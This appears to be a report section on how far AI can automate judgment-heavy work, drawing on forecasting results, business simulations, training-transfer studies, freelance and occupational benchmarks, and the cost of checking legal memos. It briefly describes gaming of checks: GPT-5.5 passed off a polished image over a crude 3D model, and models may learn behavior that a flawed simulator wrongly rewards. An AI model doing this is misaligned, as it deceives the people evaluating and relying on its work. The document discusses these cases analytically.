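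Metaculus has better evidence on this point, because its professional forecasters and AI systems answer the same questions before anyone knows the answers. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores of the AI team against the professionals, where 0 would be a tie:

| Season | AI team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
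| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The gap in summer 2026 was far too small to show that the professionals were better (p = 0.935), though four of the ten professionals beat every individual AI system. The AI team consisted of the ten best systems. A team of all 274 systems scored −12.08, so choosing which systems to include helped more than pooling their forecasts.

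In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) suggests why AI caught up at forecasting, which seemed to depend so much on judgment. He thinks human forecasters often use judgment as a shortcut when a full analysis would take too long, whereas an AI system can do the analysis. For a question about Ethiopia, an AI system from Preseen, a company de Neufville works with, read official election results in Amharic. If he is right, some work that looks like pure judgment may be a substitute for research that nobody had time to do, and similar shortcuts may be common in strategy.

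It is less clear whether AI will go much further. Alexander, in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, quotes a prediction by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events. They think that chance causes most of the remaining error and that the best humans are already near the limit. The results so far fit this view, but they also fit the possibility that AI is passing the human level and will continue to improve. Alexander expects the answer to be fairly clear within a year.

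### From forecasts to decisions

A manager deciding whether to enter Brazil needs conditional forecasts, which estimate the company's profits if it enters and if it doesn't. A forecast of the Brazilian economy alone is not enough. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions in about late 2025 and found that it did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts Alexander spoke to expected AI to get better at conditional forecasting gradually. They thought it was still behind top superforecasters, but wouldn't guess how it compared with an average smart person.

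Even an accurate conditional forecast can lead to a bad decision. Companies that enter Brazil may earn more than companies that stay out because only strong companies try it. A forecaster could then correctly predict high profits that entering did not cause. One remedy is to make many conditional forecasts that vary only the decision and hold the company's strength, the exchange rate and other factors fixed. People would find this exhausting, but an AI system could do it for a little more money. At least one company already tries something similar, although Alexander knows of no study of how well it works.

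Such a study is difficult because nobody can observe what would have happened after a different choice. The institute's researchers are therefore using *Freeciv*, a computer game about building civilizations. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on to see directly what that decision caused.

### Simulated companies

Several groups have built business simulations that work on the same principle. Simulating years of trading takes little time, and researchers can repeat a run to average out luck or put a different manager in charge of the same company.

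*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) had 16 models run a fictional software company for 500 simulated days. Each started with $1 million and no customers, and had to set prices, buy advertising, fund research and negotiate with large clients. The models had to infer how satisfied customers were and what they would pay from sales, cancellations and complaints. Each model had three attempts. Only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished any attempt with more than $1 million. Their best runs ended with $12.6 million, $11.3 million and $2.4 million, respectively.

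A fixed set of rules with no AI in it made $15.8 million, more than the models did. It kept prices constant, concentrated on a few groups of customers and adjusted capacity to recent use. But the researchers had chosen these rules by trying many variants in the simulator, while the models started each attempt with no experience of it. The result is therefore better evidence of how much fast, repeated feedback helps than of whether AI can do strategy.

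Judging strategists by their successes can also mislead. GPT-5.6 Sol's $11.3 million came from one of three attempts, and it went bankrupt at around day 190 in the other two. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) found similar variation between runs of a simulated online shop, where Qwen3.7-Max finished one simulated year with $6,290 and another with $358,790. The simulation always responds to the same actions in the same way, so the difference came from the model's decisions. Ten of the benchmark's 90 runs ended in insolvency, including some by strong models.

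Yan, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *CEO Arena*, supply the missing comparison. Eight models each ran a company in a shared market for 500 days. The researchers then replayed the market eight times, each time with a fixed rule in place of one model, and kept the economic conditions and the other seven managers the same. They did all this under three sets of conditions. Some of the results were:

| Manager | Average profit or loss | Compared with the fixed rule in the same company | Effect on the combined profit of all eight companies |
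|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +$117,000 | +$116,000 | +$467,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +$98,000 | +$132,000 | −$90,000 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | +$8,000 | +$23,000 | +$157,000 |
| Fixed rule | −$47,000 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −$314,000 | −$327,000 | −$458,000 |

GPT-6 Astra earned the highest average profit, but GPT-5.6 Sol had a slightly larger gain over what the fixed rule earned in the same position. An ordinary company sees only the first column. The last column matters to anyone who would train a model on profit, because Sol's gains came partly at its rivals' expense, while the rivals did better with Astra in the market than with the rule.

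Three models beat the fixed rule on average profit in this simulation in September 2026, but none had done so on *CEO-Bench* in June. Progress may explain some of the difference, but much of it probably comes from the simulations themselves, since GPT-5.6 Sol lost to the rule on *CEO-Bench* and beat it here. In a third simulation, *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), models ran farms, roasters and shops in a coffee supply chain for 90 days. Claude Sonnet 5.5, the successor to the model near the bottom of the table, earned the most, just ahead of GPT-6 Astra.

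Developers could train models in such simulations, which would turn strategy into gradable work, but the simulated market would need to behave like a real one. Chen, Narasimhan and Liu mention an earlier benchmark in which a language model played the supplier and could be persuaded by unrealistic promises. They used explicit rules for customers' behavior to avoid this, but any set of rules leaves something out, and a model trained for long enough would learn whatever behavior the rules wrongly reward. Flight simulators work because engineers can check them against real flights, but developers would have few real market entries to check a simulated one against.

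### Trials in real companies

Some business decisions already produce fast results and allow a fair comparison. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports on an online retailer that tested seven uses of AI, including product descriptions and a chatbot for shoppers, by randomly choosing which customers would encounter them. The experiments ranged from 30,000 to 13 million participants. By the formula for luck, even the smallest, if split evenly, would have a good chance of detecting a difference of less than two percentage points. At this scale, a retailer can use sales to evaluate even work that may look creative, such as writing product descriptions.

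Advice on running a whole business is harder to test. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) describes a five-month experiment with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. Some, chosen at random, could ask an AI mentor for advice over WhatsApp, while the others received a standard business guide. The mentor was built on GPT-4, a model from 2023.

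The mentor had no detectable effect on average revenue or profit, though a trial of this size could easily miss a modest one. But owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with the mentor, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%. The two groups differed in which advice they acted on, but Otis and colleagues found no sign that they had asked different questions or received different advice.

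This suggests that the difficulty of evaluating strategy can limit AI's usefulness even when some of its advice is good. The stronger owners seem to have been better at choosing suggestions that suited their business, and the weaker ones were harmed by suggestions they couldn't assess. The result may not hold for 2026 models, which might give fewer bad suggestions. It also concerns AI as an adviser, and an AI that made the decisions itself wouldn't depend on the owner's judgment in the same way.

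A later trial, by Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning, had much more positive results. According to a 2026 summary by the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, they studied 515 fast-growing startups and showed a randomly chosen group how other companies had reorganised their work around AI. Compared with the other startups, that group found 44% more uses for AI, mostly in product development and strategy. They were also 18% more likely to win paying customers, and their revenue was 1.9 times as high. The trial tested the effect of knowing where to use AI. The founders still chose the strategy, and the gains could have come from building products faster rather than from deciding better which ones to build.

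Researchers could test AI advice on market entry in the same way, by randomly choosing which companies receive the advice and letting every company make its own decision. To detect a rise in the success rate from 50% to 55%, they would need about 3,100 companies considering a new market and five years to see the results, by which time nobody would still be using the model they had tested.

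## Whether skill carries over from gradable work, and what forecasters infer

A developer who can't wait five years to learn whether strategic advice was good could instead train a model on mathematics and programming and hope that it also gets better at strategy. Carry-over, which papers usually call transfer or generalization, is improvement on judgment-heavy work that results from training on gradable work. If carry-over is strong, developers can largely avoid the problem of grading strategy. Difficulty in evaluating work slows automation by making training harder only if carry-over is weak and substitutes such as rubrics don't make up the difference.

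Skill may carry over well from gradable work because very different jobs need many of the same skills. An adviser on market entry has to break a large question into smaller ones, notice when two sales figures conflict and keep the client's aim in mind through weeks of detailed work. A programmer who rebuilds a payment system needs the same habits, so a model could learn them there. But training strengthens whatever earns the reward, which may limit how much carries over. A model that trains on programming may mostly learn to run tests, which doesn't help it plan a company's entry into Brazil, and no programming task penalises it for misjudging which customers will stay loyal.

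### Greenblatt's case for a large gap

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (April 2026) presents evidence of a large gap between AI performance on easily checked tasks and on other tasks ("SWE" stands for software engineering). Its author, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, argues that developers can use easy checks to train a model, and the model can use them while it works, by writing tests, running them and fixing whatever fails. On many other tasks, models make poor decisions and have trouble noticing their mistakes. When a test exposes a mistake, even an hour later, the model can try again.

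Greenblatt measures the gap with METR's "time horizon", the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, based on how long a skilled person would need. He estimated that by March 2026 the horizon was between a month and several years on software tasks that were easy to check and needed no new ideas. That was around 20 times as long as on METR's own tasks, and he had expected a factor of about 4. METR's horizons doubled roughly every 3.5 months in 2025, so a factor of 20 is about 15 months of progress at that pace.

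Some of Greenblatt's evidence came from his own experiments. He had AI agents work on two software projects that he thought would take people between 3 and 30 years of labor, and judged that the agents did 3 to 12 months' worth of useful work. They did much less well on an AI research problem that was also easy to check but already had a very good solution, making between a few days' and slightly over a week's progress. They mostly made small adjustments, and were poor at finding good ideas and choosing which to pursue. Greenblatt didn't identify the projects, so other people can't check his estimates. But the contrast suggests that the factor of 20 reflects tasks that were easy to check and also needed no new ideas.

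METR's tasks are mostly well defined and METR can grade them, so the factor of 20 doesn't measure how poorly skill carries over to judgment-heavy work. The model often can't check its own progress on these tasks, and Greenblatt thinks this matters much more than whether developers can grade them. He estimates that the horizon on ordinary tasks inside AI companies is a half to a third of METR's, a gap of only about four to six months of progress at the 2025 pace. If he is right, easy checks help mainly while the model is working on a task. Better training would still leave an AI strategist with no test to run on its plan for Brazil, though a human strategist has none either.

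Greenblatt thinks skill from gradable work carries over only weakly to what he calls taste and judgment, meaning sensible decisions in cases that aren't straightforward. He finds that these are improving substantially more slowly than models' general ability to carry out tasks. He suggests this may be because models get their taste either from reinforcement learning in the relevant field or from pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text. He estimates that progress from pretraining is two to three times slower than AI progress overall. An improvement in judgment that would take one year at the overall pace would then take two or three, so it would be delayed, but not indefinitely. He could also make up for some of the poor judgment in his own projects by having the AI work much more thoroughly, though this meant a lot of low-value work.

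### Training on one kind of work and testing on another

Mathematics is the usual starting point for experiments on carry-over. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 publicly available models that were good at mathematics and found that most of them had not made similar gains elsewhere. They then trained one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers. Another learned to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions. These were the average scores:

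| Type of test | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7% | 53.8% | 49.8% |
| Other reasoning, such as science, programming and planning | 30.2% | 51.0% | 45.3% |
| Tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions | 45.7% | 53.2% | 21.1% |

Both copies learned mathematics, but the copy trained by imitation lost more than half its score on tasks that need little reasoning. The training method may therefore explain why skill did not carry over in so many existing models. But the gains from reinforcement learning were uneven. About two-thirds of the improvement on reasoning outside mathematics came from a single planning test, on which the model had started at 11%. On a set of medical questions, its score rose only from 37.6% to 40.2%.

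Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, got a more discouraging result for professional subjects. They compared 18 models with the versions they were trained from. Models trained on mathematics or programming gained 11.1 percentage points on mathematics and 5.8 on programming, but lost 0.3 points on tests that drew mainly on law, finance and medicine. In a controlled experiment, training a very small model on mathematics made it worse at those subjects, and the gap between its performance on mathematics and on everything else widened as training continued.

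The two studies' results probably differ because they started with different kinds of models. Huan and colleagues used a model that had only been pretrained and still had general habits to learn, such as working through a problem in steps. Hu and colleagues chose models that could already follow instructions, and several had already learned to reason at length. If carry-over consists mostly of such general habits, a model will get most of the benefit early, and further training on mathematics will add little outside mathematics. That would make it less likely that ever more gradable training will produce a good lawyer.

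Both sets of tests had answer keys, however, so neither shows whether skill carries over to work without one. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer by testing open-ended conversation. The researchers trained copies of a small model on 5,000 prompts each, some on mathematics problems with an answer key and others on ordinary chat requests scored by a reward model. They also compared these copies with General-Reasoner, which other researchers had trained from the same starting model on 46 times as many questions with known answers.

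| Training | Mathematics test | Chat test: AlpacaEval | Chat test: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 71.6% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics with an answer key | 79.8% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| General-Reasoner: many subjects with known answers | 77.0% | 30.3% | 65.0% |
| Chat requests with a reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

On one chat test, a small model trained on mathematics, with no chat requests, made 45% of the gain that direct training produced, and on the other it made 71%. That carry-over is substantial, but General-Reasoner, with its much larger supply of gradable questions, did hardly any better at conversation. Carry-over seems to have levelled off short of the gain from direct training, whereas Yin and colleagues found that conversation kept improving as they added more chat requests.

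Skill also carried over in the other direction. The model trained on chat requests, without being given any correct answers, did almost as well at mathematics as the one trained on mathematics. Perhaps much of what each model learned was how to reason its way to an orderly answer. Another AI model judged both chat tests, so the advantage of training directly on chat may partly reflect preferences that the judge and the reward model share. The gap on Arena-Hard remained about as large after a correction for length and formatting, so those alone don't explain it.

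Longer tasks give models more opportunity to learn habits that are useful elsewhere. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained a much larger model on 363 office tasks that involved documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web research, and used a program to grade each result. None of the tasks involved software engineering, but the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, rose by 5.8 percentage points.

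Ritchie and colleagues work at Surge AI, which sells training data and so has an interest in finding carry-over, but they also looked at how training changed the model's behavior. The trained model reread less material, wrote shorter changes to the code and was nearly twice as likely to run a formal test. It also kept better track of the overall goal while working on details. In office work, a model that loses track of the goal might cancel a cheap, little-used software subscription to meet a budget and so break another tool the company needs. The case for strong carry-over relies on skills like these. Ritchie and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that the length and structure of the office tasks caused the improvement.

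Similarly, *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports that Kimi K2.7 Code improved by 4.7 to 20 percentage points on six other benchmarks after training on 1,700 programming tasks. But this experiment and the one on office work show skill carrying over from one kind of gradable work to another. The most direct test would be to have lawyers or executives assess a model's advice before and after the model trained on gradable work, and no experiment described here did that.

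### Freelance projects that people judge

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures progress on work that no program can grade. It contains 240 projects that professionals had already completed, most of them for clients on freelance websites, including product designs, architectural plans, animations and data analysis. Half took the professional more than 11.5 hours. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators then decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work and whether it meets the brief as well as the professional's work did. The researchers had tried giving evaluators a detailed rubric for each project, but found that work could meet the criteria and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design.

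In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. If AI could improve quickly only where a program grades the work, the rate should have stayed near 2.5%.

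The jump looks sudden partly because the index counts only successes, which hides gradual progress. The same thing happened when twelve models tried to reproduce an AI safety experiment. If the quality of a model's work varies from project to project along a bell curve and the client's standard stays fixed, a success rate of 2.5% puts that standard 1.96 standard deviations above the model's average. The distance falls to 1.00 at 15.8% and to 0.22 at 41.3%. On this scale, the rise from 15.8% to 41.3% was a slightly smaller improvement than the rise from 2.5% to 15.8%, although it added almost twice as many percentage points.

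The index doesn't measure how much of this progress came from skill carrying over from gradable work. Developers may have trained their models directly on design and office work, as Surge AI did. The agents were also better equipped by mid-2026. The Center for AI Safety gave them more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours for each project, and a second AI agent that criticised drafts until it approved them or the budget ran out.

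Freelance projects are also easier to judge than strategy. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires dealing with other people and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. A client can decide whether to pay for a ring design on the day it arrives. The evaluators agreed with each other more than 94% of the time, but this is weak evidence that the work is easy to grade, because nearly all the submissions were bad. Two evaluators who each accepted 2.5% of submissions at random would agree 95% of the time. Their agreement on the much better work of late 2026 would be more informative.

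AI judges had more trouble evaluating these projects than people did. The Center for AI Safety adjusted an AI judge until it accepted about as much of the older models' work as people had. The adjusted judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for people, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3% for people. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude. A judge can catch this only by inspecting the 3D file, and current AI judges have difficulty operating 3D software. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help to track progress. But using it as a grader in training would risk teaching a model to fake its pictures.

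### Thousands of ordinary work tasks

Freelance projects cover only part of the economy, mostly visual work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested models on a much wider range of written work. They took 6,648 tasks from the US government's catalog of occupations, leaving out those where a language model was unlikely to save at least 10% of the time. They wrote up to two realistic examples of each task and gave them to a selection of 41 models. People with experience of the work then rated the answers, making more than 60,000 assessments on a scale from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant a manager could use the answer without edits.

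Across all the models, 60% of answers were usable without edits, and 27% were better than an average worker's. The best models improved from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025 on tasks that take a person an hour and a half. These were some of the rates for different kinds of work, averaged over old and new models:

| Kind of work | Usable without edits |
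|---|---|
| Healthcare practitioners and technicians | 64.9% |
| Community and social service | 61.5% |
| Management | 56.0% |
| Computing and mathematics | 55.6% |
| Business and finance | 55.6% |
| Law | 49.8% |

AI is not much better at computing than at management and social work, although it should be if it were good only at what developers can grade. Newer models also improved by similar amounts in most kinds of work. Law comes last, which fits the argument about grading, but it is only six percentage points behind computing.

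A serious weakness of the comparison is that evaluators may find mistakes more easily in some fields than in others. A programmer can often see that code won't work, but a manager can't tell from reading a sensible-sounding plan that it will fail in two years. Survey respondents judged how a manager would receive the answer, so a plan could get full marks and still be bad advice. Computing and management could therefore look equal partly because management work is hard to grade. The tasks also differ in length, averaging 20 hours of a person's work in computing and 4 hours in healthcare.

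Mertens and colleagues distinguish between two ways AI might spread through the economy. It could come as a crashing wave, suddenly going from failing to succeeding at a narrow set of tasks, or as a rising tide, gradually improving at nearly everything. They found a rising tide, because AI's success depended only slightly on how long a task would take a person. A task ten times as long had a success rate about 6.6 percentage points lower, a much smaller drop than METR found on software and research tasks. The Center for AI Safety found no drop on freelance projects. Outside programming, the length of a task seems to be a poor guide to whether AI can do it.

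Mertens and colleagues estimate that the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years. A failure rate of 30% in late 2025 would fall to about 7.5% after two halvings, and they project success rates of 88% to 97% by 2030. They regard this as a fast scenario because it assumes that progress continues at the same pace, but the newest models they used to measure that pace date from 2025. The projection covers only tasks where the request contains all the necessary information and the answer fits in 700 words, so it offers little evidence about jobs in which the hard part is finding out what the client needs.

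### What benchmarks leave out

*Benchmarking Real Work* argues that benchmarks make AI look better at long tasks than it is, because they favor gradable work. Long tasks in real jobs are more often vague or hard to check, and those that reach a benchmark are unusually clear. Models are also especially good at tasks where they can measure their own progress, and benchmarks over-represent these too.

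*Tracking difficulty with feature portfolios* points out that matching tasks by length doesn't remove the bias. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of clear two-hour tasks and 40% of vague ones, and on 60% of clear eight-hour tasks and 20% of vague ones. In real work, half of the two-hour tasks and four-fifths of the eight-hour tasks are vague. The model then succeeds on 60% of real two-hour tasks and 28% of real eight-hour tasks, so its time horizon is somewhere between two and eight hours. But on a benchmark where nine in ten tasks are clear, it would succeed on 56% of the eight-hour tasks, and its horizon would seem longer than eight hours.

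*Benchmarking Real Work* proposes collecting vague tasks from engineers' ordinary work. Before starting a task, an engineer saves the state of the project and a rough description of the goal. After the engineer has done the work, an AI agent gets the same starting point, and the engineer judges whether its result could have replaced their own. Somebody who has just done the work should be able to judge this in less than 5% of the time the work took. The proposal still wouldn't cover strategy documents or exploratory research very well, because even the person who wrote a strategy may not know whether it was good.

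Epoch AI made a similar complaint in February 2026, and compared the use of benchmarks to looking for lost keys only under the streetlight. A member of its staff instead tried to automate three of his own tasks and forecast when AI would succeed at each on its first attempt:

| Task | Result in February 2026 | Chance of success by the end of 2026 | Even chance of success by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild a website that runs an economic model | Working website, but wrong predictions and missing features | 10% | Late 2027 |
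| Write an article about a set of survey results | Readable, but with so many small errors that he would rather start again | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Copy a finished article to two websites | Main text copied to one site, with invented footnotes | 10% | Mid-2028 |

He expected the article to take longest, although he found it easier to do himself than the website. One of his reasons was that AI companies have trouble improving the quality of writing because it is hard to measure. But work can also be slow to automate for reasons unrelated to grading. The agents failed badly at the copying task because they were poor at operating a web browser, even though anyone can check whether the footnotes on a web page match the original.

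Newer models still look weaker on real work than their benchmark results suggest. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results, but Fable 5.2 was 17 percentage points ahead when people graded the models' work by hand. The benchmarks evidently did not capture a difference that mattered to the people who would use the work.

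### How forecasters use the argument

The economist Daron Acemoglu built the difficulty of grading into a forecast of AI's economic effects in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He began by estimating how much AI would raise productivity over ten years if all the affected tasks were equally easy for it to learn:

productivity gain = share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving

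0.66% = 4.6% × 14.4%

He then reduced the result, because the cost savings came from experiments on tasks that are easy to learn. In what he calls hard-to-learn tasks, good decisions depend on context, and AI has no objective measure of success to learn from. The reduction was about a fifth:

0.66% × (1 − 0.20) = 0.53%

For example, a reduction of this size would follow if 27% of the affected work were hard to learn and AI saved only a quarter as much on that work as on the rest, since 0.27 × 0.75 is about 0.20.

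Acemoglu's forecast depends very little on carry-over, though it is sometimes taken as a warning about how much work AI cannot learn. With perfect carry-over, the gain would still be only 0.66%. The forecast is low mainly because he expects AI to affect less than a twentieth of the economy's tasks within ten years, and to save a modest amount on each. Epoch AI observed in February 2026 that AI's economic effects were still muted, which is consistent with his forecast. The progress on freelance projects makes his discount for hard-to-learn tasks look too pessimistic about what AI can do, but it doesn't refute the forecast, which also depends on how many employers find AI worth using.

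Greenblatt assumes that less skill carries over from gradable work than many forecasters who expect rapid automation do, yet in April 2026 he gave a 30% chance that AI research would reach "parity" by the end of 2028. By parity he means that a leading AI company would be better off firing all its human researchers and programmers than going back to the AI of 2020. His median date for parity was early 2031. His probability for the full automation of AI research in 2028, a slightly higher bar, had risen from around 15% to 26%.

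The gap between easily checked tasks and METR's tasks was five times larger than Greenblatt expected, and he moved his forecast earlier. This makes sense because the gap widened through unexpectedly fast progress on easily checked work, while progress elsewhere had not slowed. He also thinks much AI research depends less on brilliant ideas than on fast, competent engineering, so an AI with mediocre taste could still speed it up a great deal. A widening gap is therefore not in itself a reason to expect later automation.

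His forecast for 2028 can't be checked yet, but the evidence since April on his view that judgment improves slowly is mixed. Success on freelance projects has risen from about 4% to 41%, and METR reported in November that models were improving both on research tasks with checkable answers and on those that are hard to score. But Epoch's staff still found the best models' work below their standard.

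The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario "AI 2027", expects much faster progress. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all the contributors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies chose to slow development substantially. Before the update, the contributor with the earliest forecast had given only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. The contributors now also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

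Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. That speed-up could come largely from writing code and running experiments, which are easy to check. To replace the best researchers, AI would also have to choose which experiments are worth running, so the forecast requires judgment to improve nearly as fast as the gradable parts of the work. Judgment could improve that fast through carry-over from gradable work, or through direct training on research decisions, especially if AI helps develop the training methods. The group now estimates that its earlier forecasts were too late, which is a reason not to assume a long lag in judgment. But the forecast could be wrong even if the speed-up estimate is right, because at the end of 2027 AI agents might do nearly all the engineering while people still choose the experiments.

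## What checking costs, and how this plays out in law

A law firm may have an AI system that writes good memos and still hesitate to send them to clients without reading them first. On the trust route, this hesitation slows automation even where training has succeeded. The size of the slowdown depends largely on how much it costs to check a memo compared with writing one.

### When delegation pays

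Suppose a lawyer needs five hours to write a memo, and an AI system can draft one for almost nothing. If the lawyer checks every draft and repairs the bad ones, delegation pays when:

AI cost + checking cost + (error rate × repair cost) < cost of human work

If one draft in five contains a serious error and each repair takes two hours, repairs average 0.4 hours per memo. If checking takes one hour, the lawyer spends 1.4 hours per memo and saves 3.6. If checking takes 4.5 hours, the lawyer saves only six minutes.

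A better model doesn't help much in the second case. Cutting the error rate from 20% to 2% would raise the time saved from six minutes to about 28, because the lawyer would still spend 4.5 hours checking each memo.

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey calls this burden a "verification tax" in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026). He cites a randomized trial in which experienced programmers took about 19% longer when they used AI on their own projects, largely because they spent time instructing it, waiting for it and correcting its work. The trial used AI from 2025, which was much weaker than today's. But programmers can check code by running tests, so even checkable work can take longer to delegate than to do.

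A firm can also skip the check. Unchecked delegation pays when:

AI cost + (AI error rate × loss per error) < human cost + (human error rate × loss per error)

Suppose an undetected error does as much harm as losing 100 hours of work, and 5% of lawyers' memos contain one. A human memo then takes five hours of work and adds five hours of expected losses, for a total of 10. An unchecked AI memo has an expected loss of 20 hours if the AI's error rate is 20%, but only eight if it is 8%. So the AI can be the better choice even if it makes more mistakes than the lawyer, as long as its error rate is less than five percentage points higher. If an error does as much harm as losing 1,000 hours, that margin shrinks to half a percentage point.

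With the same numbers, checking stops saving time once errors are rare enough. A check that finds an error replaces a 100-hour loss with a two-hour repair. When the AI is wrong 20% of the time, a reliable check saves an average of 19.6 hours per memo. At an error rate of 1%, it saves slightly less than one hour, so a one-hour check takes more time than it saves. The firm can then skip the check and save nearly the full five hours, but only if it knows that the error rate is so low.

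Catalini and colleagues expect checking to become the scarce input as AI gets cheaper. In their model, computing power keeps lowering the cost of producing work, while the cost of checking it depends on human time. Hiring better checkers may not lower that cost, because an expert who works twice as fast may charge three times as much. They point out that the first popular AI products generated chat, images and short pieces of code, which users can judge in seconds.

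That pattern fits the trust route, though these were also among the first things AI learned to do well. The model may also overstate the limits on checking, since software can take over parts of it. Catalini and colleagues count those parts as automated work, so by their definition the human share of checking is whatever software cannot yet do, and that share could shrink.

### Using samples to check less

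A firm can estimate how often the AI makes serious errors by thoroughly checking a sample of its memos. If that rate is *p*, the chance of finding no serious errors in *n* independent memos is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After *n* memos without a serious error, the firm can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*n*.

For 500 clean cases, the limit is 0.6%. The firm in the example needed a rate below 1%, so 300 clean memos would be enough. One error among 500 would raise the limit to about 0.95%.

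Checking 500 memos at 4.5 hours each takes 2,250 hours, more than a year of one lawyer's time. A large firm could recover that time by leaving the next few thousand memos unchecked, but a lawyer working alone may never write 500 similar ones. Sampling therefore favours standardised work and organisations that do a lot of it, including the companies that sell legal AI.

The method works only if somebody can grade each sampled case. If the reviewer misses half of all serious errors, the firm can conclude from 500 apparently clean memos only that the true rate of serious errors is at most about 1.2%. If the reviewer can't recognise the errors at all, as may happen with advice on entering Brazil, the firm can't learn anything about the error rate from a clean record.

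The sample also has to resemble later work. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) describes a lawyer who has often used an AI tool to summarise short documents and now wants it to draft arguments from long ones. The earlier results may not apply to the new task, and results from one state's law may not apply to another's. Models also change, sometimes while keeping the same name.

The American Bar Association already accepts the principle of sampling. Its Formal Opinion 512 (2024) lets lawyers check less when earlier testing of a tool gives them a "reasonable basis for relying on its results". Williams doubts that statistical methods suit legal drafting. Lawyers who use software to search a fixed collection of documents can estimate what share of the relevant ones it found, but each new draft is a separate piece of writing.

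This objection seems too strong for routine work, since a firm that files 1,000 similar debt claims can check a sample of them. It is stronger for a brief in an unusual case, where the firm has no similar briefs to sample. Williams also calls for researchers to measure error rates by task. Williams adds that lawyers need to know how serious the errors are and how likely a reviewer is to catch them. Existing studies of legal AI don't measure either of these.

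### How well people catch AI errors

The calculation so far has assumed that a check finds every error, but people often accept wrong answers from AI. Shaw and Nave, at Wharton, gave nearly 1,400 people a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. According to GIPA's *The evidence underneath*, the participants consulted an AI on more than half of the puzzles. Their accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 15 when it was wrong. On those figures, an AI that was right more than 37.5% of the time would raise average accuracy, even though it led some people away from answers they would have found alone.

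Lawyers checking documents may do better than people solving puzzles, especially if the AI shows its evidence. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on debt cases in which the defendant never responded. A court can then rule for the company suing if the company's documents meet certain legal requirements. Los Angeles court staff spend about four minutes on each case, although the average file has 55 pages.

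The researchers built an AI assistant that assessed each requirement and quoted the passages it relied on. They randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without it, with up to ten minutes per case. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and about 26% faster. They gained most where they had to search many pages for a particular fact. For example, they made 62% fewer mistakes about whether the documents supported the balance owed.

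The assisted students caught most of the assistant's errors, though they accepted some that unaided students avoided. The assisted students were also more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements. But there were few defects to find, and some remained hard to spot. When the documents did not show who had owned the debt, students in both groups noticed only half the time.

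The form of the AI's output seems to matter. Worledge and colleagues describe an earlier trial in which 206 law students read legal complaints. AI highlighting cut their reading time by 30% without a measurable loss of quality, while AI summaries improved neither speed nor quality. Highlighting keeps the original text in front of readers, but to find out what a summary left out, they have to go back to the whole document.

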